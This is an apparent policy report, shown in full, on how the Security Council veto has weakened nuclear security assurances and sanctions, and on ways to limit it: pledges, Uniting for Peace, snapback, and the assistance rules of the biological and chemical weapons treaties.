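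The veto did more damage to sanctions. The European Union, the United States, Japan and others cut much of their trade with Russia, but they could not require other countries to do the same. Russia supplied about 2 percent of India's imported crude oil before the war and more than a third in 2023. China also increased its purchases. A binding Council decision would have made most of that trade unlawful, although governments have evaded Council sanctions before.

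Ukraine was offered some technical help similar to the kind Resolution 984 describes. In August 2022 the European Union announced that it was sending Ukraine 5.5 million potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, because of the fighting around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Resolution 984 invites such aid only after a nuclear attack, but European governments didn't need an invitation to send it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept staff at the plant since September 2022, but it needed Russia's cooperation to get there because Russian troops occupy the site.

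Efforts to secure compensation have advanced despite Russia's veto power, though Ukraine has yet to receive reparations from Russia. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of damage, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia in March 2022, set up the register in The Hague in 2023. The register began taking claims in 2024 and had received more than 80,000 by December 2025. That month some 35 signatories, including the European Union, signed a convention to create a claims commission, which will examine the claims and decide how much is due.

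The register is working in 2026, but the commission cannot start until its convention has 25 ratifications and enough money. Neither body can make Russia pay. The obvious source of compensation is the roughly €210 billion of Russian central bank assets held in the European Union, but in December 2025 European leaders decided to leave those assets frozen and instead borrow €90 billion to lend to Ukraine. Governments can bypass a veto to set up a court-like process more easily than they can collect money from a nuclear power.

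### When a permanent member protects another state

The case of Syria's chemical weapons is the closest parallel to a promise of Council action over a banned weapon. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical arsenal. The Council endorsed the plan unanimously in Resolution 2118. It also decided that if Syria failed to comply, or anyone used chemical weapons there, it would "impose measures under Chapter VII". This was much firmer than anything in Resolution 984, because it used the word "decides" and referred to enforcement.

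Investigators later found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on people and companies linked to those attacks. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The 2013 decision had specified a trigger and a kind of response, but imposing the measures still required a new resolution, which a permanent member protecting Syria could veto.

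Russia then used its veto to end the inquiry. The Council, with Russia voting in favour, had created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to identify who was behind such attacks. The team was run with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed its renewal, two days before the team was due to report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia called the team's methods unsound and vetoed two more attempts to extend its mandate in November, including a Japanese proposal for a thirty-day extension.

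In these debates, Russia disputed the evidence about who had used sarin but never defended its use. A government can protect an attacker this way while claiming to uphold the ban, and it could probably reconcile a similar vote with its 1995 declaration on nuclear weapons.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen members wanted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions, which the others refused. Russia also had a direct interest in the panel's work, which included investigating reports that it was buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force because they have no expiry date, and Russia would need a new resolution to remove them. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the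 United States, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the Council's authority to ask other governments for information.

A month later Russia vetoed a draft from the United States and Japan on nuclear weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which Russia is a party, already bans placing such weapons in orbit. The draft would have affirmed that duty and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons to be placed in orbit. American officials had said that Russia was working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied. Its ambassador dismissed the draft as a political manoeuvre and argued for a ban on all weapons in space. The veto stopped the Council from restating an existing rule, even though no state had been attacked.

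| Vote | What the draft was for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| October 2017 | Renewing the Syria inquiry | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| February 2022 | Deploring the invasion of Ukraine | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2022 | Rejecting the annexation of four regions | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| March 2024 | Renewing the North Korea panel | 13 | 1 | 1 |
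| April 2024 | Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Russia cast a veto in every case in the table, but the United States has also often used its veto to protect a partner, Israel. In February 2024, for example, it cast the only vote against a draft demanding an immediate ceasefire in Gaza, which thirteen members supported.

### From these votes to a nuclear attack

None of these votes followed a nuclear attack, which would change how governments behave. In 2014 and 2022, Russia vetoed texts that carried no penalty, so the safest inference is that a permanent member that had just used a nuclear weapon would be very unlikely to let through sanctions against itself.

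Other governments might well respond more firmly to nuclear aggression than they did over Ukraine. In November 2022 China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Europe. Later that month the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared such use or threats "inadmissible". Some of the countries that abstained in 2022 would probably vote against a nuclear aggressor, which would isolate it further but could not override its veto.

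The Syrian case is the best guide to how a protector might behave, though an imperfect one. Monitoring stations around the world would detect a nuclear explosion, and its debris could help identify the weapon's origin, so the facts would be harder for a protector to dispute than after a sarin attack. Russia's votes in 2013 and 2015 show that a protector sometimes cooperates. Syria handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, though it kept others back.

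We can't tell from the votes whether the assurances have deterred anyone. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but it had many reasons not to, and the most specific public warning came from the United States. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons there. The United States had the means to act alone, and Sullivan did not make its response depend on the Council.

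### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's parties could draw their own conclusions when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The agenda, reproduced by the non-proliferation research centre CNS (2026), listed Resolutions 255 and 984 by name under "Security assurances". The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the discussion centred on negative assurances, which shared a section of the draft outcome document with disarmament.

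The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, began with a fairly ambitious text and cut it repeatedly, seeking agreement. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), he removed or weakened several passages, including stronger wording on legally binding negative assurances. He also removed a reference to no first use. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute much of the weakening to the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments. According to Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), the Arab Group complained at the end that the last draft did not reflect its demands on negative assurances.

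The draft's language on Ukraine also became weaker, although the European Union accused Russia in its closing remarks of undermining the treaty through nuclear threats. The third revision dropped a paragraph expressing "grave concern" about Ukraine's civilian nuclear facilities. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) interprets this as a concession to Russia. The final version also omitted the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant.

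The dispute over Iran involved a different permanent member. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, although the agency's board has found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Like Ukraine, it had been attacked by a nuclear power with conventional weapons, which the positive assurances do not cover. Iran wanted the conference to condemn the strikes, the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and neither gave way.

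Review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so any party can block them, not just the five with a veto in the Council. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so alone in 2022 (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). This time Viet decided that agreement could not be reached and never put the text forward. Elbahtimy points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that this spared the objectors from having to block it in public. He adds that the diluted draft had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it was adopted.

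So the parties agreed on nothing new about positive or negative assurances. Their 1995 decision that "further steps should be considered" still stands, as do Resolution 984 and the five declarations. The next review conference will not meet until 2031.

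## Can the veto be limited or bypassed inside the UN?

In 2026 the NPT's parties left Resolution 984 unchanged, and removing the veto from the UN Charter would require the consent of the five states that hold it. Governments that object to the veto have therefore tried to discourage its use, dispute its legality or take the blocked matter elsewhere. Most of them had other crises in mind, but a fair test of each approach is whether it would have delivered any of the help that Resolution 984 describes, such as an investigation, sanctions, practical aid or compensation.

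### Promises not to veto

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, because NATO members expected Russia, and perhaps China, to veto any authorisation. Later that year, planners in the French foreign ministry began working on ways to curb vetoes in humanitarian crises. Their work led to a political declaration that France and Mexico launched in 2015. It proposes that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counted 107 supporting states in March 2026. Eleven African states joined that May, bringing the total to 118, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto*.

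A second pledge dates from the same year and covers elected members as well. The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), now 27 states that campaign for better working methods in the Council, drew up the text, which appears in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action against genocide, crimes against humanity* (2015). Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution intended to prevent or halt mass atrocities. By March 2026, 130 UN members had signed. They can still abstain, and seven abstentions are enough to defeat a draft. They can also vote against a draft by arguing that it is not "credible", a word Britain made a condition of its support.

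Among the permanent members, only France backs the French-Mexican declaration, and only France and Britain have signed the code. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989. Russia, the United States and China have joined neither pledge, and they have cast most of the vetoes. Security Council Report counts 320 up to the end of 2025, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94, and the two governments that have held China's seat 21.

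A nuclear strike on a city would almost certainly involve war crimes, so a draft resolution imposing sanctions on the attacker should fall under the code. If both pledges had existed in 1995, France and Britain would have found it harder to veto help under Resolution 984. But if Russia, China or the United States had been the attacker or its protector, the victim would have been no better off.

### A debate after every veto

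In 2012 five small states asked the General Assembly to call for restraint in using the veto in atrocity cases and for an explanation of every veto. They withdrew their draft after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority. Liechtenstein, one of the five, later led a wider group with a more modest proposal, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022 as Resolution 76/262. France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and Security Council Report suggests that the three saw the resolution as a way to draw attention to Russian vetoes with little downside for themselves.

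Under the resolution, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain its veto, although as of March 2026 every state in that position had chosen to speak.

The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025, on subjects including North Korea, Syria, Mali, Gaza, Sudan and weapons in space. The United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* records that it met again in April 2026, after Russia and China had vetoed a Bahraini draft on the Strait of Hormuz. It held further debates in October on sanctions against Iran and in November on Western Sahara.

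None of these debates overturned a veto, and the resolution gives them no power to do so. On 30 October, Russia vetoed the renewal of a 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The mission was already being wound up when Gaston argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly should use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, conceded at the October debate that the initiative "cannot substitute for effective" Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

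Vetoes have not become rarer either. Permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. Relations among the great powers worsened over the same period, so there might have been more vetoes without the debates, but nobody has shown this.

If a veto had blocked the Security Council's response to a nuclear attack, the attacked state would have had a guaranteed hearing before 193 governments, where it could have asked for the medical and technical aid that Resolution 984 invites them to send. But ten working days is a long time for burn patients to wait for specialists, and the state could have asked for the same aid by letter on the first day.

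### Why the duty to abstain is rarely applied

The Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes, and Council members once took this rule seriously. Between 1946 and 1951, India complied four times, Britain three times and Egypt once. The scholar Enrico Milano found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was a rare exception in 1960, when it cited the rule in declining to vote on its complaint that Israel had removed the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

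The rule's wording makes it easy to avoid. A member can argue that the Council is considering a "situation" and not a "dispute", that it is not itself a party, or that the draft falls under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. Sponsors sometimes leave the chapter vague to help reach agreement.

The permanent members also have little interest in holding one another to the abstention rule. When Russia vetoed the draft on Crimea's referendum in 2014, no Council member objected that it should have abstained. Security Council Report thinks the other four permanent members may have worried that someone would use the same argument against them. In a debate on the Council's working methods in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council called on members to follow the rule, and no Council member joined them.

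Supporters of the rule have several ideas for reviving it. Larry Johnson, a former UN lawyer, proposes that sponsors cite Chapter VI in the draft, so that a party to the dispute cannot later claim the draft falls under another chapter. The Assembly could define a "dispute" and a "party", or ask the International Court of Justice to do so. During the Assembly's 2025–26 session, some states circulated a draft resolution encouraging compliance with the rule but did not put it forward, according to *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026).

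The duty to abstain would be useful after a nuclear attack. The Council investigates disputes under Article 34, which is in Chapter VI, so an attacker with a permanent seat could not lawfully veto an inquiry. It would probably also have to abstain on a recommendation about compensation, but it could still veto sanctions.

### Whether some vetoes are unlawful

Jennifer Trahan, an American law professor, argues that international law already limits the veto, so a permanent member may act unlawfully if it blocks measures against genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. She relies on the Charter's purposes, on treaties such as the Genocide Convention, and on *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that no state may set aside. In September 2025 Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, urged the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether such vetoes are legitimate. Trahan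 has also suggested asking the Court, but thinks governments and scholars could first build more support for the argument.

Critics doubt that any such obligation exists. Ian Johnstone, one of the sceptics whom Security Council Report cites, points to the 2005 summit, where world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities but carefully worded the text so that the Council would have no legal duty to stop atrocities. This is a good answer to the claim that the Council must act, but a weaker answer to Trahan, because a state could be free not to help and still be forbidden to obstruct others.

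A nuclear attacker would also argue that it had acted in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake, and that its veto had therefore not shielded any crime. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in such a case.

The larger difficulty is that even if the Court found a veto unlawful, the defeated draft would not become a resolution. The Court stated in its Namibia opinion that it has no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN bodies. Trahan's argument would have given governments a better reason to impose their own sanctions on a nuclear aggressor, but it would not have obliged reluctant governments to do so.

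### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly can also take up the matter itself. It created a procedure for this in November 1950 with the Uniting for Peace resolution, when Soviet opposition had deadlocked the Council over the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no veto applies. The Council has used the procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022, and the Assembly five times.

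Recommendations in an emergency session need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, so no state can block one alone. Because abstentions do not count, blocking a recommendation takes just over a third of those who vote yes or no.

The procedure makes it easier for the Assembly to meet but does not expand its powers. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss peace and security and make recommendations, but only the Council's decisions bind members. Article 11 also requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. In its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted "action" as coercive action. It added that the Assembly can create working bodies, including peace operations, provided that any state where they are deployed consents.

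The 1950 resolution provides for the Assembly to recommend armed force "when necessary". The Assembly has done so only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. Lawyers still disagree about whether this did more than endorse what the Council had already decided. The Assembly can safely recommend that states defend the victim of an armed attack, since the Charter already permits that. It cannot legalize force that the Charter forbids, so a state facing only a threat would gain less from a recommendation.

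South Africa shows how much weaker a recommendation is than an order. In 1962 the Assembly asked members to break off diplomatic relations with the apartheid government and stop trading with the country, but its main trading partners kept trading. The Council imposed a compulsory arms embargo in 1977, after Britain, France and the United States had vetoed several stronger measures.

The procedure's greatest success came in 1956, against two permanent members. Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire. The Council then voted, over their objections, to call the General Assembly's first emergency session. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egyptian consent. British and French troops had left by the end of December. But American financial pressure did much to persuade Britain, and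 neither Britain nor France had the support of a superpower. An attacker with a nuclear arsenal and a strong economy would be harder to pressure into withdrawing.

The Assembly could have filled one important gap for a victim relying on Resolution 984 by setting up its own inquiry if a permanent member vetoed one. It did this for Syria in December 2016, when it created a body to collect evidence of crimes there. Investigators of a nuclear attack would mainly need access to the victim's territory, and the victim would presumably agree. The Assembly could also have recommended aid, sanctions and a register of damage like the one it later recommended for Ukraine, but each government would still have decided for itself whether to take part in sanctions.

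### Bernard Baruch's proposal

These methods all leave the Council's voting rule in place. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed an exception to that rule. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

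Baruch wanted fixed penalties for violations such as illegally possessing or using a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants, or interfering with its work. He recognised that under the Charter a permanent member could veto its own punishment. He therefore proposed an exception for atomic violations alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". States would have accepted this exception by joining the atomic agreement.

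Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a different plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. He rejected any change to the permanent members' veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the early UN, so without a veto, a Western majority could have imposed penalties on it. It was also building its own bomb, and Baruch's timetable would have required it to admit inspectors and give up control of its atomic industry while the United States still had a working arsenal.

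In December 1946 the Soviet Union made a small concession. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that once the Council had set up inspection bodies, no government could use the veto to obstruct their daily work. Permanent members could still veto punishment. That month the commission approved the main points of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work.

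Some Americans thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue. Dean Acheson, who had supervised the report behind the plan, believed the punishment clause added nothing and would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a voting rule would not settle that. His own report had relied on warning time. If a state seized an atomic plant, everybody would know long before that state could build many bombs.

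Baruch's rule would have done more for the states given assurances under Resolution 984 than any of the methods above. Nine votes would have been enough to order sanctions against any nuclear attacker, including a permanent member. Acheson's objection would still have applied to military help, because a majority vote cannot make a government fight. The rule also needed the consent of the state it was most likely to restrain. In 1995 Ukraine suggested that the permanent members give up the veto in nuclear cases, and none of the five accepted.

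### What Bunn and Timerbaev proposed

In 1993 two former NPT negotiators, Bunn and Timerbaev, looked for arrangements that the nuclear powers might accept. They proposed keeping the veto but asking the five permanent members to pledge not to use it "except as a last resort", which they thought had been the practice since 1990. They also suggested new permanent seats without a veto for Germany, India and Japan, and perhaps for one state each from Africa and South America.

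A larger Council might have had more authority, but each of the original five permanent members could still have blocked it. The pledge would have failed for a similar reason. A government accused of nuclear aggression, and facing sanctions or worse, would surely decide that its veto was justified as a last resort.

Their draft declaration therefore provided for action outside the Council. Besides the sentence on self-defence after a failed vote, it contained a warning that "collective or individual responses" would counter any use of nuclear weapons against a protected state. The warning also covered any "subnational group", such as a terrorist organisation. Resolution 984 does not mention such groups. The drafts protected every state observing an international obligation not to acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not it belonged to the NPT.

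These texts would have made it easier for a willing state to justify helping the victim after a veto, but mandatory sanctions would still have needed a Council vote.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

The Council went further in July 2015, in Resolution 2231. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the Council's sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore used a reverse trigger, a rule that a measure takes effect unless a vote stops it. Diplomats call this one "snapback".

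UN News (2025) explains paragraph 11 of the resolution, which works together with paragraph 12 as follows.

1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council that another participant has committed "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
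3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, its earlier sanctions return at the end of the 30 days.

This reverses the veto's usual effect. To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no permanent member voting against, so France, Britain or the United States could each have restored the sanctions alone by voting no. Russia and China had no sanctions resolution to veto, and delay would not have helped Iran, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing.

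The notification step proved to be the weak point when the United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the other Council members disputed its right to do so, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government treated them as in force.

The next attempt had a much better legal basis. France, Germany and Britain, all still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026). They had to act soon because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September, a draft to preserve the sanctions relief won only four votes. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which only Algeria and Pakistan joined them in supporting, according to the United Nations. The UN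 Secretariat says the sanctions returned on 27 September.

| Date | Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keeping the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 26 September 2025 | Six more months of relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 9 June 2026 | Holding a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 17 September 2026 | Extending the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

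Russia and China refused to accept the outcome. The Russian envoy Dmitry Polyansky insisted that no snapback had happened or ever would, RFE/RL (2025) reported. The two governments argue that the Europeans' notification was invalid because they had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. Russia adds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended the Council's work on the subject, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). This second argument depends on the first, because if the notification was valid, the sanctions had already been back for three weeks when the resolution expired.

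Most Council members side with the Secretariat. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that in June 2026 Russia objected to a meeting on the sanctions committee and lost the procedural vote. But winning such votes has not made the committee work. In September it had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen Council members can delay an appointment.

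The reverse trigger revived the panel of experts along with the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but they were never approved. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, as reported in Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Like the North Korea panel in 2024, the panel needed an ordinary vote to continue, which a veto can block, because its mandate had an expiry date. The sanctions have no expiry date, and the Secretariat and most members consider them still in force.

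Compliance is therefore hard to measure. The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Western governments apply them, while Russia and China deny that they exist. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of blocking the experts to hide prohibited dealings with Iran, but without a panel the Council has no impartial investigators to check. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, told RFE/RL in 2025 that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel, and by that test it has so far failed. France is studying other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea.

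A similar clause in Resolution 984 would have strengthened the victim's position considerably. In April 1995 the Council could have agreed on a set of sanctions that would take effect 30 days after a notified nuclear attack unless it voted otherwise. States would then have had a legal duty to cut off trade with the attacker. An attacker with a permanent seat could not have vetoed the sanctions, and to stop them it would have needed eight other votes and no opposition from the other four permanent members.

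The Iranian case also suggests how such a clause might fail. The attacker and its friends would deny that the notification was valid, or that the attacker was responsible, and would keep trading. The clause's success would depend largely on who could notify the Council and who identified the attacker. The investigating body would need a mandate with no expiry date, and no single government should be able to block the appointment of its members.

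The five permanent members also probably would not have agreed to such a clause. The reverse trigger they accepted in 2015 was aimed at Iran, whereas a general clause on nuclear attacks would have covered the five themselves. A false accusation could then have left one of them under sanctions that any of the other four could keep in place indefinitely. The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same resistance from any powerful state that might become a target of such a clause.

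## How do other treaties organise help for a victim?

Unlike Resolution 984, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing and possessing biological weapons, legally obliges its parties to help a victim. Under Article VII, quoted in UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*, each party promises to "provide or support assistance", within the terms of the UN Charter, to any other party that requests it, but only if the Security Council decides that the requesting state "has been exposed to danger as a result of violation of the Convention".

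The promise to "provide or support" assistance matches the wording of Resolution 255, which the Council adopted four years earlier. Article VII does not specify the kind or amount of help, so a party could meet its duty by giving very little. But a state can be "exposed to danger" before anyone has attacked it, so the article probably covers threats as well as attacks.

A permanent member can veto the Council's decision because it is not procedural. A veto would stop the duty from arising, but any government could still send vaccines or doctors voluntarily. The parties have agreed at several review conferences that states may give emergency assistance on request while the Council is still considering the matter. Paragraph 5 of Resolution 984 invites states to do roughly the same after a nuclear attack, and in both cases they may decline.

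Even without a veto, the Council would find it hard to conclude that somebody had violated the BWC. Doctors may need weeks to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one. A state outside the treaty cannot violate it, and it is unclear whether an attack by a terrorist group would count as a violation. The BWC also has no inspectors. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack at any member state's request, without a Council vote, but the Council would still have to decide whether there had been a violation.

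*The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018) calls Article VII one of the convention's more obscure provisions. According to UNODA, no state has invoked it since the convention entered into force in 1975.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

A party that suspects a violation can also complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Council had never applied this article when Russia lodged a complaint on 24 October 2022. According to Security Council Report, Russia argued that Ukraine and the United States had not adequately explained their biological activities in Ukraine. The two governments had answered the same allegations the month before, at a meeting of the convention's parties in Geneva.

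Russia proposed that all fifteen Council members form a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the vote on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft was seven votes short, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

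Most of the abstaining members that explained their votes objected to Russia's case, not to the idea of an investigation. Mexico's representative said that a complainant has to supply evidence and that Russia had not done so. He also thought it unrealistic to set up a commission and receive its report within 28 days. Norway's representative found it "deeply problematic" that the state making the complaint had also drafted the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an Article VI investigation before the Council set a precedent.

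The nine-vote requirement was therefore enough to stop a complaint that most members found weak. The veto would have mattered only if the complaint had been strong. The United States, one of the two accused states, voted on the draft and could have blocked the investigation even if all fourteen other members had supported it.

### Attempts to make Article VII usable

In 2022 the BWC's parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its provisions on assistance. In the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair proposed voluntary guidelines that a victim could use as a template for the information it sends to the Security Council with its request for assistance. He also proposed a database of what each state needs and can offer, such as mobile laboratories, response teams and individual experts. The parties had already decided at their 2016 review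 conference to support such a database.

The convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, would run the database. The unit has three permanent posts and one temporary post, and the draft would raise the total to seven. With American funding, the unit helped hold a workshop on Article VII in May 2026 and a tabletop exercise that July, in which participants talked through an imagined emergency. UNODA says that delegations have provisionally agreed the draft recommendations on assistance.

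That agreement lapses unless the group adopts the rest of the report by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. The sessions of December 2025 and February 2026 both ended without a final report. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

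None of these proposals would change who decides that Article VII applies. A good template might save the Council time, but it would not change the vote of a permanent member determined to protect the attacker. The database would do more for a victim facing a veto, because willing governments could use it to organise help without waiting for the Council.

### The timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention

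The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the Security Council no part in the decision to help a victim. Its parties created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a Director-General, a staff of inspectors and an elected Executive Council. OPCW's *Article X* allows a party to request help if it considers that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or has used riot control agents such as tear gas against it as a method of warfare. A party can also request help if it considers itself threatened by activities of "any State" that the convention prohibits to its parties. The attacker therefore need not be a party to the treaty, and the victim can start the procedure on its own judgement.

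1. The victim sends its request, with supporting information, to the Director-General, who immediately passes it to the Executive Council and all parties. The Director-General also forwards it to the states that have volunteered emergency help.
2. Within 24 hours of receiving the request, the Director-General opens an investigation.
3. The investigation should take no more than 72 hours. The Director-General can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time, with a report at the end of each period.
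4. The Executive Council meets within 24 hours of receiving a report. It then has another 24 hours to decide, by simple majority, whether the OPCW should provide further assistance.
5. If the Council agrees, the Director-General must provide the assistance immediately.

Article X also sets a 12-hour deadline, but it is unclear whether this limits how long the Director-General has to forward the request or how soon the volunteers should dispatch their help. The second reading makes better sense, because the Director-General must already forward the request "immediately".

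If the 72 hours run from the start of the investigation, the vote should come within six days of the request, or nine days if the Director-General extends the investigation once. Article X sets no limit on the number of extensions. Six days is fast for an international organisation but far too slow to help somebody who has inhaled a nerve agent, which can kill within minutes.

The Director-General's emergency power matters more for those victims. If there is sufficient proof of casualties and immediate action is indispensable, the Director-General must take emergency measures without waiting for a vote, and need only keep the Executive Council informed. This power does not cover threats, and the Director-General can use only the resources that the parties have set aside for such emergencies.

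Nobody has to identify the attacker at any of these stages. The investigators establish the relevant facts and what further help the victim needs. Under the BWC, by contrast, the Council must find a violation before the duty to assist arises. A government that wants to shield an attacker therefore has less reason to obstruct help under Article X, because it can vote to send gas masks without accusing anyone.

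### An executive council without vetoes

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 41 members, each with one vote and a two-year term. They come from five regional groups, which give some preference to countries with large chemical industries. No member has a permanent seat, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election.

The Council normally needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance, so 14 members can block a decision. Assistance needs only a simple majority, which makes blocking harder. If that means a majority of all members, as it does for the Council's procedural votes, 21 must vote in favour, so 21 must withhold their support to block assistance. An accused state with a seat may vote, but it would need 20 others to join it. The Council has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive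 Council*, and a chair who kept looking for consensus could use up much of the 24 hours.

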